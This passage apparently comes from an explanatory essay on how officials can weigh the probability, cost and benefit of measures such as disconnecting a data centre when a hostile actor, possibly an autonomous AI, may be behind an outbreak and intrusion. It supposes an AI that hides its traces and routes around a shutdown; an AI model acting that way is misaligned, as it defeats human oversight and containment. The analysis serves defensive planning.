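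Officials also need to use the right p for each measure. The 84% was the probability of one hostile actor, who might be a person. If one such actor in ten is an AI acting on its own, the probability of an AI is 8.4%, just below the 9% threshold for a measure that costs 100 and works only against an AI. Replacing stolen passwords works against any intruder, so officials can judge it by the full 84%. Once the calculation allowed for a natural outbreak alongside a two-part attack, the probability that one actor had caused all three strands was about 27%. Officials should use that figure for precautions against a second release of the disease.

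### How uncertain the numbers are

Nobody would know p precisely. The analyst who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 100,000 reached 34% from the three strands alone. At 0.5% and 34%, the two analysts would agree about searching the files but disagree about the data centre. Decisions about cheap measures are less sensitive to such disputes, but they can still change. Allowing for the way outbreaks encourage rumours and delay repairs would lower the 0.5% estimate to about 0.16%, which still justifies the search. Allowing instead for ten different plans that a hostile actor might have followed would lower the 0.5% to about 0.05%, which would justify the search only if it could be done for half the cost.

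C can be hard to measure even afterwards. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments after WannaCry and estimated the true total at over 19,000. The health department did not know what the disruption had cost. Some measures have a low C mainly because people can reverse them quickly. Gruetzemacher compares them to the automatic halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast. He also argues that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make officials more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. Under the rule, halving C for the data centre measure from 100 to 50 would lower its threshold from about 9% to about 4.5%.

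L depends on whether the measure works. Disconnecting the data centre costs 100, so an L of 999 means it prevents damage worth 1,099. If it works only half the time, L falls to about 450 and the threshold doubles to about 18%. If it works one time in twenty, it prevents damage worth about 55 on average, which is less than it costs, so L is negative and no probability is high enough to justify disconnecting the data centre. This is a serious objection to shutting down the internet if a capable AI could route around the shutdown.

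A very large L creates the opposite problem. If L were a billion and C were 100, a measure would pass at a probability of one in ten million, so almost any frightening theory could justify it. Extreme measures can also do extreme harm, as the danger of nuclear war shows, so officials who imagine the worst case for L should also imagine it for C. They should also ask how much of the feared loss the measure would prevent.

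The three quantities can also depend on each other. An AI that hides well would leave few traces, which keeps p low, and it might also be harder to contain, which lowers L for most measures. But it might do much more damage if nobody tried to contain it, which raises L. Officials could not tell which effect was larger without knowing something about the AI.

Officials do not always have to choose immediately between disconnecting a data centre and doing nothing. It makes sense to first try a search that costs 1, because it might find the trace that raises p from 0.5% to 84%. But an attack can be over within days, as the one on Hugging Face was. If getting permission to compare the files took two weeks, officials would have to decide without the search result.
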